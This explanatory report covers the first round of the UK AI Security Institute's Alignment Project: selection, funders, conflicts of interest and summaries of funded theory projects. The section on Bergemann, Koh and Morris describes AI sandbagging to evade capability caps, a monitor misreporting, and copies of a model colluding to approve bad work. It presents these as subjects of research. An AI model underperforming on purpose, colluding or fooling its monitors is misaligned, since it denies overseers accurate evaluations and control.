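# Grants awarded in the Alignment Project's first funding round

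## How the call worked and how 60 projects were chosen

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on AI alignment, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It opened its first call on 30 July 2025 and received more than 800 applications. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 grants, to projects in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The main public record of the outcome is UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

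AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human oversight. Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data and then on feedback, rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. A system trained this way can end up with aims or behaviour that its developers and users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* gives the example of a model that does well on its training measure and then acts unsafely in a different setting. AISI worries most about systems more capable than today's, for which present methods may fail. Its alignment team wrote in its research agenda that no known technical safeguard is reliable past artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work.

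AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It had run smaller grant schemes before. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the earliest selected 20 projects on society's resilience to AI risks, and the Challenge Fund of March 2025 offered up to £200,000 per project. The Alignment Project used much the same procedure as the Challenge Fund, with larger grants and money from many sources. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* names the original backers, including Canada's AI Safety Institute, the research charity Schmidt Sciences, the AI company Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which supplied cloud computing credits. By the time of the awards, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, bringing the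 total to £27 million.

### What the call asked for

Applicants had to address at least one of two questions from UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

AISI then broke these questions up by academic discipline. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven areas, in rough order from the most theoretical to the most empirical:

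- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory (how much computation it takes to solve a problem or check an answer)
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods, including ways to estimate the risk of very rare failures
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward)
- cognitive science, chiefly the errors people make when they supervise AI
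- interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model)
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation (adjusting a trained model and drawing out what it can do)
- AI control (limiting the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned)

The Alignment Project said on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, that it had deliberately picked "areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". AISI published no measure of neglect to support this judgement. The list also reflects what AISI's own staff already worked on, as AISI acknowledged. Many of its questions concern debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was lead author of the 2018 paper that introduced the idea. AISI told readers not to take the level of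 detail in an area as a sign of its importance, and invited proposals on problems outside the list.

The call was organised by discipline because AISI's alignment team expects that many of the gaps in current approaches can become well-defined problems inside existing fields, where people who have never worked on AI safety could solve them. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes an example. Economists often study a principal who hires an agent without knowing everything the agent is able to do. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that the principal's best choice in this situation is a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of what the work produces. The result assumes that the agent can't do the principal severe harm, for example through sabotage. That assumption is in doubt when the agent is a capable AI system. AISI therefore asked what arrangement is best when severe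 harm is possible and every reduction in the chance of harm may also make the system less useful, which economists can study without training any models.

### From expression of interest to award

AISI opened the call to researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and companies in any country, subject to checks on their finances and legal status. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives the details. A lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, which kept most PhD students from leading a project, though they could join one. Researchers without an institution could also apply, and AISI expected to pair them with an organisation that would receive and manage the money. Companies might receive venture capital instead of a grant, in return for a stake in the business. An institution could submit any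 number of applications, provided each was distinct.

Everyone began with an expression of interest, a short form due by 10 September 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed the five earlier research outputs most relevant to the proposal. AISI first screened the forms for eligibility. Its Research Sponsors, the experts who would later coach the shortlisted applicants, then reviewed the rest against five criteria:

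1. Relevance: the proposal addresses a well-defined problem within the fund's aims.
2. Feasibility: the team can do the work in the time and for the money requested.
3. Innovation: the work goes beyond small improvements on what exists.
4. Actionability: it will produce tangible outputs, and there is a route by which someone will use them.
5. Capacity: the people have the expertise and track record to deliver, and the budget is reasonable.

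A proposal had to pass all five criteria. AISI gave no weights, and when an applicant asked which criterion counted most, it replied that reviewers would judge the forms as a whole.

Each shortlisted applicant then worked with an assigned Research Sponsor for about four weeks, until the full application was due on 15 October. Sponsors could advise on the research's scope, methods, risks and budget, and they checked the proposal before submission. UK AISI later wrote that applicants had used this time to refine their plans and their "theory of change", an account of how the research would achieve its intended effect.

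AISI kept the Research Sponsors out of the final assessment because a sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal may end up arguing for it. A separate panel reviewed the full applications and made recommendations, and a selection board decided which projects to fund.

The guidance also allowed each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria. The clearest public case of a funder steering its own money is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that runs part of Canada's AI safety programme. Davidson (2025) announced in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that the Canadian contribution, of up to $1 million, was specifically for Canadian research. Canadian proposals could therefore draw on money that proposals from other countries could not, whatever the panel thought of them. Brooks (2026) presented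 four Canadian projects in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, each with one year of funding and a possible second.

### How hard it was to win a grant

The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 of those, or about six in ten. It gave the number of applications only as "800+", so the shortlisting rate and overall success rate are approximate. AISI shortlisted 12.6% of applications and funded 7.5% if there were 800, or 11.2% and 6.7% if there were 899.

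Some 700 proposals therefore failed at the short-form stage, and only 41 after a full application. If AISI followed its published procedure, its own Research Sponsors made the early rejections, and the independent panel never saw those proposals. The schedule also gave the Sponsors little time. According to the guidance, applicants would hear by 17 September, a week after the deadline, and 800 forms of up to 1,200 words could total nearly a million words. Some forms will have arrived early, and the review may well have taken longer than planned, as AISI's February announcement did not give the actual date of the shortlist. Applicants rejected at this stage got no individual feedback.

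The separation between coaches and judges, the procedure's main protection against favouritism, covered only the last 101 proposals. The first cut may still have been sound, because a reviewer can often see quickly that a proposal is off topic or that the team has no relevant experience, and AISI had invited newcomers to apply.

### Grant terms

Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million, and AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months (4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly). The fund covers all eligible costs, including salaries, computing and travel, but not lobbying or equipment meant mainly for use after the project.

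Grantees receive payment monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. They must therefore spend their own money first, which is easier for a large university than for a small non-profit. UK AISI had moved to monthly payments in an earlier scheme because applicants would otherwise have waited until the end of the project for their money. It kept monthly payments for the Alignment Project and allowed one advance payment in exceptional cases.

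Grantees own what they produce, but UK AISI required them to give the fund a free, worldwide licence to use the results, with the right to sublicense them. The licence is non-exclusive, so grantees can still license or sell their work elsewhere. AISI left publication restrictions to case-by-case decisions and warned that venture investment might come with more restrictions than a government grant.

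During a project, the grantee typically has a monthly call with the Research Sponsor. At the end, the grantee submits a final report on findings and deliverables, and the fund's team checks it against the agreed outcomes. A grantee who cannot finish may have to return part of the money. The agreement is with the institution and ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

### The timetable and the February announcement

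AISI planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025. It wanted projects to start within about two weeks of a signed agreement but would consider starts as late as March 2026. The public announcement came on 19 February 2026, the same day the government published its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The text of the release is dated 20 February, when the AI Impact Summit in India was closing.

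The announcement came three months after the planned window ended, and neither AISI nor the government gave a reason for the gap. The November dates were only for notifying applicants, so grantees may have known the result well before February.

### Conflicts of interest and the funders

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, was on the fund's advisory board from its launch. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the 60 grants for an AI system it calls Scientist AI. How much this matters depends on what the board did, and the official descriptions differ. The UK government called the fund "guided by" the board at the launch and "led by" it in February. On the fund's website, UK AISI says the advisers guide its "direction and research focus". None of these descriptions mentions advisers scoring proposals, which was the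 job of the Research Sponsors, the panel and the funders under the application guidance.

An adviser can still have influence before scoring begins, by helping to choose what the call asks for. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* names "scientist-AI" in its summary of one priority area. LawZero's proposal therefore fitted the call very well, and would have done so under an entirely fair panel. There is no evidence that Bengio wrote that line or had any part in the decision on LawZero. LawZero was also not the only grantee whose approach the agenda had singled out. AISI's economics questions cite papers by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who also received grants and do not appear among the advisers.

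AISI told applicants in August 2025 that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. It did not define a conflict there or explain whether an adviser with ties to an applicant would have to withdraw from any part of the process. When AISI presented LawZero's project in February, it introduced Bengio as the founder but did not mention his seat on the advisory board or name the reviewers. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking how AISI applied its rule to this project, the case where it most obviously mattered.

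The companies' funding raises a different worry, that a funder might favour research that suits its own methods or products. Anthropic and AWS backed the fund before the first proposal arrived, and OpenAI joined later with £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. One of the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter, was already on OpenAI's board, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* on the AI news site Transformer.

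OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not "influence the existing process" and only raised the number of already vetted projects that the fund could afford in that round. It added that it wanted outside teams to pursue ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans. The dates make the claim about the process fairly believable, because applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced its grant, and AISI had planned to finish its decisions in November. If the account is right, OpenAI's money let the fund support projects further down an existing list without changing the list's order.

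OpenAI's assurance still comes from an interested party. The guidance allowed each funder to score proposals itself, and OpenAI was in effect saying that it had not done so. Its assurance does not cover Anthropic or AWS, which were in the coalition while reviewers were reading the proposals.

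## The awards in numbers: projects, money, countries and the second round

The 60 awards made in February 2026 went to projects in eight countries, while applications came from 42. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the home page of the fund's website, gave the count as "over 60", with no explanation of the change. AISI may have made a few more awards in between, from the 41 shortlisted proposals that had missed out. The new wording may also just be loose, since the UK government had already used both "some 60 projects" and "60 projects" in different places. The averages below use 60 because it is the only exact figure.

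### Who the grantees are

AISI's announcement described three of the projects and linked to a full list of awardees. Other grantees have confirmed their awards through their institutions or in their papers. Brooks named four researchers at Canadian universities, and Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, confirmed two of them. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen announced its award on 10 February, nine days before AISI did. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) acknowledge an Alignment Project grant in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, and all but one of them work at the non-profit Arcadia Impact.

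The table counts only projects that AISI described in the announcement itself or that the grantee or a grantee's institution has confirmed.

| Grantee | Institution | Country | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Non-profit | Canada | An AI system meant to be safe by design |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Yale, MIT | United States | Economics of incentives and information |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford | United States | More predictable training |
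| Zhijing Jin | University of Toronto | Canada | Game theory for groups of AI agents |
| Linglong Kong | University of Alberta | Canada | Statistics of corrective training |
| Yonatan Kahn | University of Toronto | Canada | Physics data for studying how AI learns |
| Bei Jiang | University of Alberta | Canada | Estimating very rare failures |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | Models that notice they are being tested |
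| Arcadia Impact | Non-profit | United Kingdom | Training on documents about desired behaviour |

The list includes projects in the United States, Canada and Germany, three of the eight countries. Arcadia Impact works from London, so Britain is a fourth. Six of the nine projects are at universities, one is at a research institute and two are at non-profits. None is at a company, although companies could apply.

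The shares in this table are not a reliable guide to the whole portfolio. The table covers nine of the 60 funded projects, or 15%, and Canada accounts for five of them largely because CIFAR publicised all four of the grants it paid for. AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, which is a reason to expect them to be unusual. AISI also listed cognitive science among the winners' fields, but none of the nine is a cognitive science project, and none is mainly about cryptography or computational complexity, the two areas at the top of AISI's research agenda.

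### Where the £27 million came from

The fund launched with "over £15 million" and had received another £12 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), nearly half of the new money. The remaining £6.4 million or so is harder to trace, because AISI gave no figure for any of the other new partners: Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the investor Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. Renaissance Philanthropy may not have contributed its own money, since OpenAI describes its role as helping to administer OpenAI's grant.

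Besides CIFAR's $1 million, only one contribution from the launch has a published value. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) puts the cloud credits from AWS at £5 million. Compute credits are prepaid access to cloud computing or AI models. They can be valuable to a university team, but a grantee can't use them to pay salaries.

AISI's totals do not separate cash from credits, so it is unclear whether the £15 million includes the AWS contribution. If it does, a third of the launch money was computing time, and the £27 million includes at most £22 million in cash. The cash could be less, because Transformer reported, without giving a value, that Anthropic would also supply computing resources. The launch offer also included venture capital from private funders, and AISI has not said whether the total counts money set aside for those investments.

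The description of the £27 million also changed. In February AISI and the government called it the funding "available" for alignment research. By August AISI had written on the home page that over £27 million "were awarded" in the first round. Only the earlier wording leaves room for money held back for a second round or for running costs. The later statement is more specific, but it is a single sentence on a web page written for applicants, and AISI published no accounts with it.

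Money that AISI has awarded may not have reached grantees yet, because they are paid in arrears. A two-year project that started in March 2026 would receive its last payment in 2028.

Former staff use a larger figure. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile on the website of a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him as leading strategy and operations for "the £30m Alignment Project". Resolution, the non-profit he later co-founded, used the same figure in its launch post. The simplest explanation is that "over £27 million" was rounded to the nearest £10 million. A late contribution of a few million pounds would also explain the difference, but AISI was still writing "over £27 million" in August 2026.

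### What a typical grant might be

The average award is £450,000, based on £27 million across 60 projects. If the total includes the £5 million in AWS credits, the average in cash is at most about £367,000. The launch money alone would have averaged £250,000 per project. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects at £450,000 each.

The average grant of £450,000 is a poor guide to what most grantees received, because very different sets of grants within AISI's range of £50,000 to £1 million add up to £27 million. All 60 projects could have received £450,000, or 25 could have received £1 million and the other 35 about £57,000 each. In the second case, more than half of the grantees would have received about an eighth of the average. The upper limit is not firm, as UK AISI wrote elsewhere on the site that it funds projects up to £1 million "and in some cases, more".

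The projects probably varied widely in cost. A theorist mainly needs time and perhaps a student or two, whereas a team that trains models needs engineers and a lot of computing. The German grant, for example, supports five researchers full time for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute. At the average of £450,000, that would be £45,000 per researcher per year to cover salary, employer's contributions and any computing costs. The actual grant may well be larger, but the institute did not publish the sum.

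### The four Canadian grants

The Canadian grants are the only ones in the table with a published amount, and they are small. Each researcher receives $165,000 for the first year, plus computing resources and expert support. Brooks did not state the currency. CIFAR is a Canadian charity announcing grants to Canadian universities, so these are almost certainly Canadian dollars. At about 1.85 Canadian dollars to the pound, the rate in early 2026, each grant is worth some £89,000. (If they were US dollars, it would be about £123,000.)

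That is a fifth of the average for the whole fund. The comparison is a little unfair because the average covers projects of different lengths and may include compute credits, which the Canadian researchers get on top of the cash. But even if every other project ran for two years, the maximum AISI recommended, the average would be £225,000 a year, two and a half times the Canadian figure.

Four grants of $165,000 use $660,000 of CIFAR's $1 million commitment. The remaining $340,000 is enough to extend two of the projects for a second year at the same rate. Extending all four would bring the total to $1.32 million, so either CIFAR expects to extend only some of them, the second-year grants will be smaller, or more money will be needed. Brooks described the amount as "up to $165K per year", so some payments may be smaller.

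CIFAR ran these awards through its research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which now has 16 projects. Amii also said that this programme funded its two researchers, but the ELLIS Institute named DSIT as the source of its grant. The £27 million is therefore better understood as a total across several funders than as a single fund in London. Members of the coalition shared a call and a review process, and at least one member then paid the researchers in its own country.

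This arrangement probably made it easier for CIFAR to join, since a charity with a Canadian programme could point to Canadian results. The $1 million is worth about £540,000, or 2% of the total, and paid for four of the 60 projects. Canada received at least five awards overall, because LawZero, which is in Montreal, is not one of CIFAR's four.

### How the fund compares with other money for alignment

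Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.) The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, or three times Open Philanthropy's figure. Spread over two years, it is $18 million a year, or one and a half times that figure. Either way, the Alignment Project added substantially to the funding outside researchers could apply for.

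The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research and belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition, had already committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. That is more than double the Alignment Project's total after OpenAI and Microsoft joined.

A single grant then overtook both in 2026. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the non-profit received a base of $108 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), with another $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing. At the same exchange rate, the base alone is about £81 million, three times the Alignment Project's total. The full amount is about £119 million, 13 times what Transformer estimated the same funder spent on the whole area in 2024.

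The Alignment Project spread its money over about 60 outside teams, many led by professors with other commitments, and aimed to bring in people from fields such as economics. Resolution, by contrast, is building one organisation, with a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and plans to spend heavily on AI systems that do part of the research. It does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. It acknowledged that hiring experienced researchers might worsen a shortage of people able to found new groups.

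Coefficient Giving was also faster. Resolution reported that its grant was confirmed six weeks after the two organizations first spoke. The Alignment Project, which had more than 800 applications to review, had planned on eight to ten weeks and announced its results after five months. A private funder that already knows the applicants can skip most of that work, but it also gives up the open competition in which an unknown applicant might have won.

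### The second round

UK AISI and the government both said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. In March, UK AISI still said on the fund's website that it expected applications to reopen then. In May, it listed two schemes on its general grants page, the Challenge Fund and the closed societal resilience grants, but no second alignment round. By August, it was saying on the fund's home page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to run "further academic grant programs" and directed readers to the general grants page for updates.

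AISI gave no reason in the August notice. If the first round used up all £27 million, a second would have needed new contributions, but AISI has not said this was the reason. The notice covers only 2026, so it does not rule out a round in 2027 or later.

If "academic grant programs" means programs only for academics, they would exclude non-profits, at least two of which won grants in the first round, as well as companies. AISI may have meant the phrase more broadly, since its Challenge Fund, which it describes as a way to work with academia, also accepts non-profits.

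For about six months, rejected applicants were publicly told that they could try again in the summer. After the change, researchers who had spent that time improving a proposal for the second round had to look for another funder.

### The staff who left for Resolution

Several people who built the fund left AISI during 2026. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote that he would soon move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a non-profit for alignment research. He planned to stay on as an adviser to AISI. He wrote that when he left Google DeepMind for the government, he had thought most of the safety research he cared about fitted best inside an AI company, but that he now saw far more scope for independent groups.

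The non-profit was Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent. Its founding team includes Irving and two others from AISI's alignment team, Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. The other four founders came from Timaeus, a research group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how models develop during training. More of AISI's alignment researchers were due to join. Resolution launched about three months or more after AISI announced the awards, since its launch post mentions the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which The Decoder reported in May 2026.

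AISI's notice about the second round changed between March and August, and the departures happened in roughly the same period. Neither AISI nor Resolution has connected the two. Irving said he left because of his family, and he wrote warmly of AISI and encouraged others to apply for his job.

Resolution's base grant includes a small budget for funding alignment research elsewhere and infrastructure that the field shares. Resolution has not published the size of this budget or presented it as a replacement for the second round.

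The existing grants did not move with the staff. The ELLIS Institute named DSIT as the funder, and DSIT's obligations do not depend on who works at AISI. In August AISI still offered grantees support from its alignment team, including an expert researcher to discuss ideas with during the project, but did not name the people who would provide it. Some contact with Resolution, the former staff's new employer, continues through research. David Africa of Resolution is a co-author of the paper by Baines and colleagues.

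The departures could still affect grantees' day-to-day work. A Research Sponsor who had worked with a team since its application would know the project well, and a replacement would have to learn it partway through. AISI did not name the sponsors when it announced the awards, so outsiders cannot tell how many grantees lost theirs.

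## Projects on incentives, preferences and the theory of training

Six of the funded projects are mostly mathematical. They study how to set rules for AI systems whose aims are unknown, how to learn what people want, and why training produces one model rather than another. So far, the only public information on three of them is a summary of a sentence or a paragraph. The other three can also be judged by published papers, though only one of those papers names an Alignment Project grant.

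### Incentives for AI systems with unknown aims

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design studies how to choose rules so that people with private information and their own interests produce the result the rule-maker wants. In an auction, for example, the seller doesn't know what each bidder would pay and picks bidding rules that lead bidders to reveal it. Information design keeps the rules fixed and changes what each party learns.

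The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow gave the best-known example of information design in 2011, before this project was funded. A prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence the judge acquits everyone, and with an investigation that always reveals the truth the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, but an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

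The prosecutor in this example never lies. An AI system that chooses which tests to run before reporting to its supervisor could be in a similar position, in which case a ban on false statements would not be enough.

UK AISI described two threads in the Bergemann and Morris project. One models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time, and the resulting trade-offs. For example, an assistant that learns a user's habits becomes more useful, but it may also learn which mistakes the user never checks for.

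The other thread is memory design, which relies on developers' ability to build AI systems that forget. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs may be unable to tell a safety test from real use, which gives it a reason to behave well in both. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) adds a privacy example in which people may share their medical history more readily with a system that deletes the records of anyone it finds unsuitable. They would need a way to check the deletion, since software can keep a hidden copy. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes running the agent on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

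The project's first paper came out in September 2026 and credits an Alignment Project grant by number. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider a designer who knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do. They assume that an agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but can't pass a test that requires an ability it lacks. They prove that the designer then only needs to consider rules under which the agent reports honestly and follows the resulting recommendation. These rules have to deter the agent from lying, from disobeying, and from doing both together.

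They apply this to sandbagging, where an AI deliberately underperforms in an evaluation. In their model, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, which the AI knows and the developer doesn't. An AI with bias b prefers an action that is too high by b. Its capability c is the highest action it can take, and the developer can cap the AI's actions. If the developer knew b and c, the best cap would be 1 − b or c, whichever is lower.

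Suppose a weaker system has a capability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.1, while a stronger one has a capability of 0.9 and a bias of 0.3. The best caps are then 0.8 for the weaker system and 0.7 for the stronger. But the stronger system can underperform, pass as the weaker one and get the looser cap.

Truthful evaluation therefore requires a cap that never falls as capability rises. If more capable systems are less biased, the developer does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If they are more biased, evaluation adds nothing, and a single cap for all systems works just as well. This result is uncomfortable for AI companies, whose safety policies tend to impose stricter conditions on models that score higher on dangerous capabilities. But it depends on the AI fully controlling how far it underperforms. Bergemann and colleagues point to techniques that may make it harder for an AI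 to hide its capability, such as adding a little noise to the model.

In another application, a weak AI monitor supervises a stronger system. The monitor knows the stronger system's bias but has a bias of its own, so giving the monitor more power can leave the human worse off. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schemes that still gives the human the ideal outcome, as long as the human knows an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The menu includes extreme actions that the stronger system takes only if the monitor misreports, and these are bad enough for the monitor that it reports honestly.

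That construction seems vulnerable to simple errors. By the paper's formulas, an honest monitor that underestimated the stronger system's bias by 0.05 would trigger an extreme action in 5% of cases.

The framework is also static, as Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge. It treats a long series of actions as one choice and does not let the designer revise the rules as it unfolds. The project therefore still needs a different model for adaptation over time, one of its two threads. Bergemann and colleagues list an agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested as future work.

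Zhijing Jin's project at the University of Toronto, one of the four Canadian projects funded at $165,000 a year, applies game theory to several AI agents working together. According to Brooks, Jin starts from the view that traditional security frameworks no longer adequately address safety, control and privacy in such settings. Jin wants provable guarantees against misaligned behaviour, and tools to help developers and policymakers stay in control.

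A guarantee in game theory usually describes an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. For example, if one agent writes code and another reviews it, honest review is an equilibrium when the reviewer gets more reward for reporting a flaw than for staying silent. To prove this for real systems, a researcher would have to know what the reviewer gains from silence. The proof also covers only changes by one agent at a time, so two copies of the same model could still learn to approve each other's bad work.

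A result by Bergemann and colleagues shows how strong the assumptions can get. In it, the designer can bring about any outcome by scoring what each agent reports about the others, but this requires free and unlimited rewards, and agents whose beliefs about one another differ according to their own aims and abilities. Current AI agents may not hold such elaborate beliefs. Jin's project would be a clear success if it produced a guarantee whose assumptions researchers could check on actual language models.

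### What people want, and how training can miss it

Stanford's Department of Management Science and Engineering (MS&E) confirmed two awards that are not in the table above. Its *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes "(Mis)aligned Preferences" as a study of the data that agents need to reflect honest human preferences. The statistician John Duchi leads the project with Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari.

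Developers commonly collect preferences by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. This data can be ambiguous no matter how much of it they collect. Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A over answer B. Every rater might find the two nearly equal and pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always want A and 40% always want B. If each rater chooses only once, the data looks the same in both cases. But a model that gives everyone A does little harm in the first case and gives 40% of people the answer they don't want in the second. Asking each rater twice would distinguish the cases, because 48% would switch answers in the first and nobody would in the second.

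Raters may also answer dishonestly. A rater in a hurry may pick the longer answer without reading it, and one with strong political views may exaggerate them to influence the model. More data of the same kind would repeat these errors. A useful result from the project would establish which questions developers should ask and how many answers they need, or that comparisons alone can't be enough. Either result would probably have to assume that people have stable preferences before they answer, but people often make up their minds while answering.

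Van Roy's other project, "A Mathematical Model of Misalignment", aims to develop a general model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which came out before the award, contains a small example of the kind of process such a model would have to cover. An agent moves between a neutral state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 and a goal worth M. It must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and then it returns to the start. At each step in the neutral state, it has a small chance ε of moving on.

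Now suppose training gives the agent a slightly wrong reward, which treats the intermediate state as good in itself. With M = 10 and ε = 0.01, any learned reward above 0.1 for that state makes the agent stay there forever, even though it has learned that the goal is worth 10. It then earns −1 per step by the true reward, while an agent with the correct reward would average about +0.09.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a newer paper from Van Roy's group, defines what would count as a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that the usual benchmarks, the best and worst possible results, are unsuitable. Falling short of the best result may be harmless, and the worst would require an AI that sets out to do harm, whereas most alignment researchers worry about one that does harm as a by-product. The paper acknowledges AISI and the Huxley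 Foundation but does not name a grant, so it is probably, but not certainly, a product of this project.

They use two other reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, which the paper makes precise as the one that the shortest computer program can describe. An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

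V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

The degree of catastrophe, η, is 0 when the agent is no better than having no agent, and 1 when it has in effect undone everything that made the world suit people better than an arbitrary one. In a toy world of 48 by 48 squares, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has an η of 0.5.

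The numbers can be computed in the toy world, but nothing in it resembles a disaster. For an example of one, the researchers use the building game Minecraft, where randomly rearranging the blocks would destroy a city that a player had spent years building. They argue informally that no very short program could describe a good city, but concede that someone could construct an odd programming language in which a very short program could.

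V is also an average over all possible outcomes, so it seems to miss a central case. In the toy world, an agent with a 99% chance of scoring 9 and a 1% chance of scoring 0 averages about 8.9. That is above the baseline, so the definition does not count the agent as catastrophic, although many people would refuse a 1% risk of losing everything. The definition also does not specify which training processes lead to catastrophic outcomes, which is the question the project set out to answer.

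### A more predictable optimiser

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the result of training easier to predict. During training, an optimiser adjusts a network's parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. Ordinary optimisers take small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, usually with some momentum from earlier steps. The process resembles a ball rolling downhill until friction stops it, possibly in a hollow far above the lowest point. It is hard to predict which hollow the ball will stop in.

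Energy Conserving Descent (ECD) has no friction. De Luca and Silverstein (2022), in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*, introduced the idea, and De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, developed a version that works as follows:

1. The researcher guesses the lowest achievable loss, F₀. The moving point gets a mass proportional to 1/(F − F₀)^η, where F is the current loss and η is a setting of at least 1. The point therefore gets heavier as the loss falls.
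2. The optimiser fixes the point's total energy, E, at the start.
3. At each step the slope of the loss changes the momentum, and the momentum moves the parameters. Since the energy is constant, the squared speed is E(F − F₀)^η. The point moves quickly where the loss is high and slowly where it is low.
4. The optimiser turns the momentum by a small random angle without changing its size. This makes the path chaotic, so that paths with nearly the same start soon separate.
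5. If a new batch of data has changed the energy, the optimiser rescales the momentum to restore it.

After enough chaotic motion, the chance of finding the network near a particular setting θ of its n parameters follows a known formula:

p(θ) ∝ (F(θ) − F₀)^(−ηn/2)

With two parameters and η = 2, halving the gap between the loss and F₀ makes a setting four times as likely. In a network with millions of parameters, this preference for low loss is much stronger, but there are also far more settings with high loss. De Luca and colleagues calculated how these two effects balance for a simple bowl-shaped minimum. With η = 1, the typical loss rises further above the minimum as the network grows, while with η = 2 it settles about as far above the minimum as F₀ is below it.

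The formula applies only once the path has mixed thoroughly, and nobody has proved that this happens within a practical training run. De Luca and Silverstein compare the problem to a particle in a box with a tiny hole that leads to a much larger space. Although nearly all the volume is outside the box, the particle may take an extremely long time to get there. They expect training to go better because the slope of the loss pushes the point towards the minimum, but they rely on experiments to show it.

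ECD also depends on the guess F₀. In *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the point stops before the true minimum if the guess is too high and never stops if it is too low. They also proved that, with a low guess, ECD crosses a tall barrier between two valleys exponentially faster than ordinary gradient descent. Their proof covers a single parameter, and their funding came from elsewhere.

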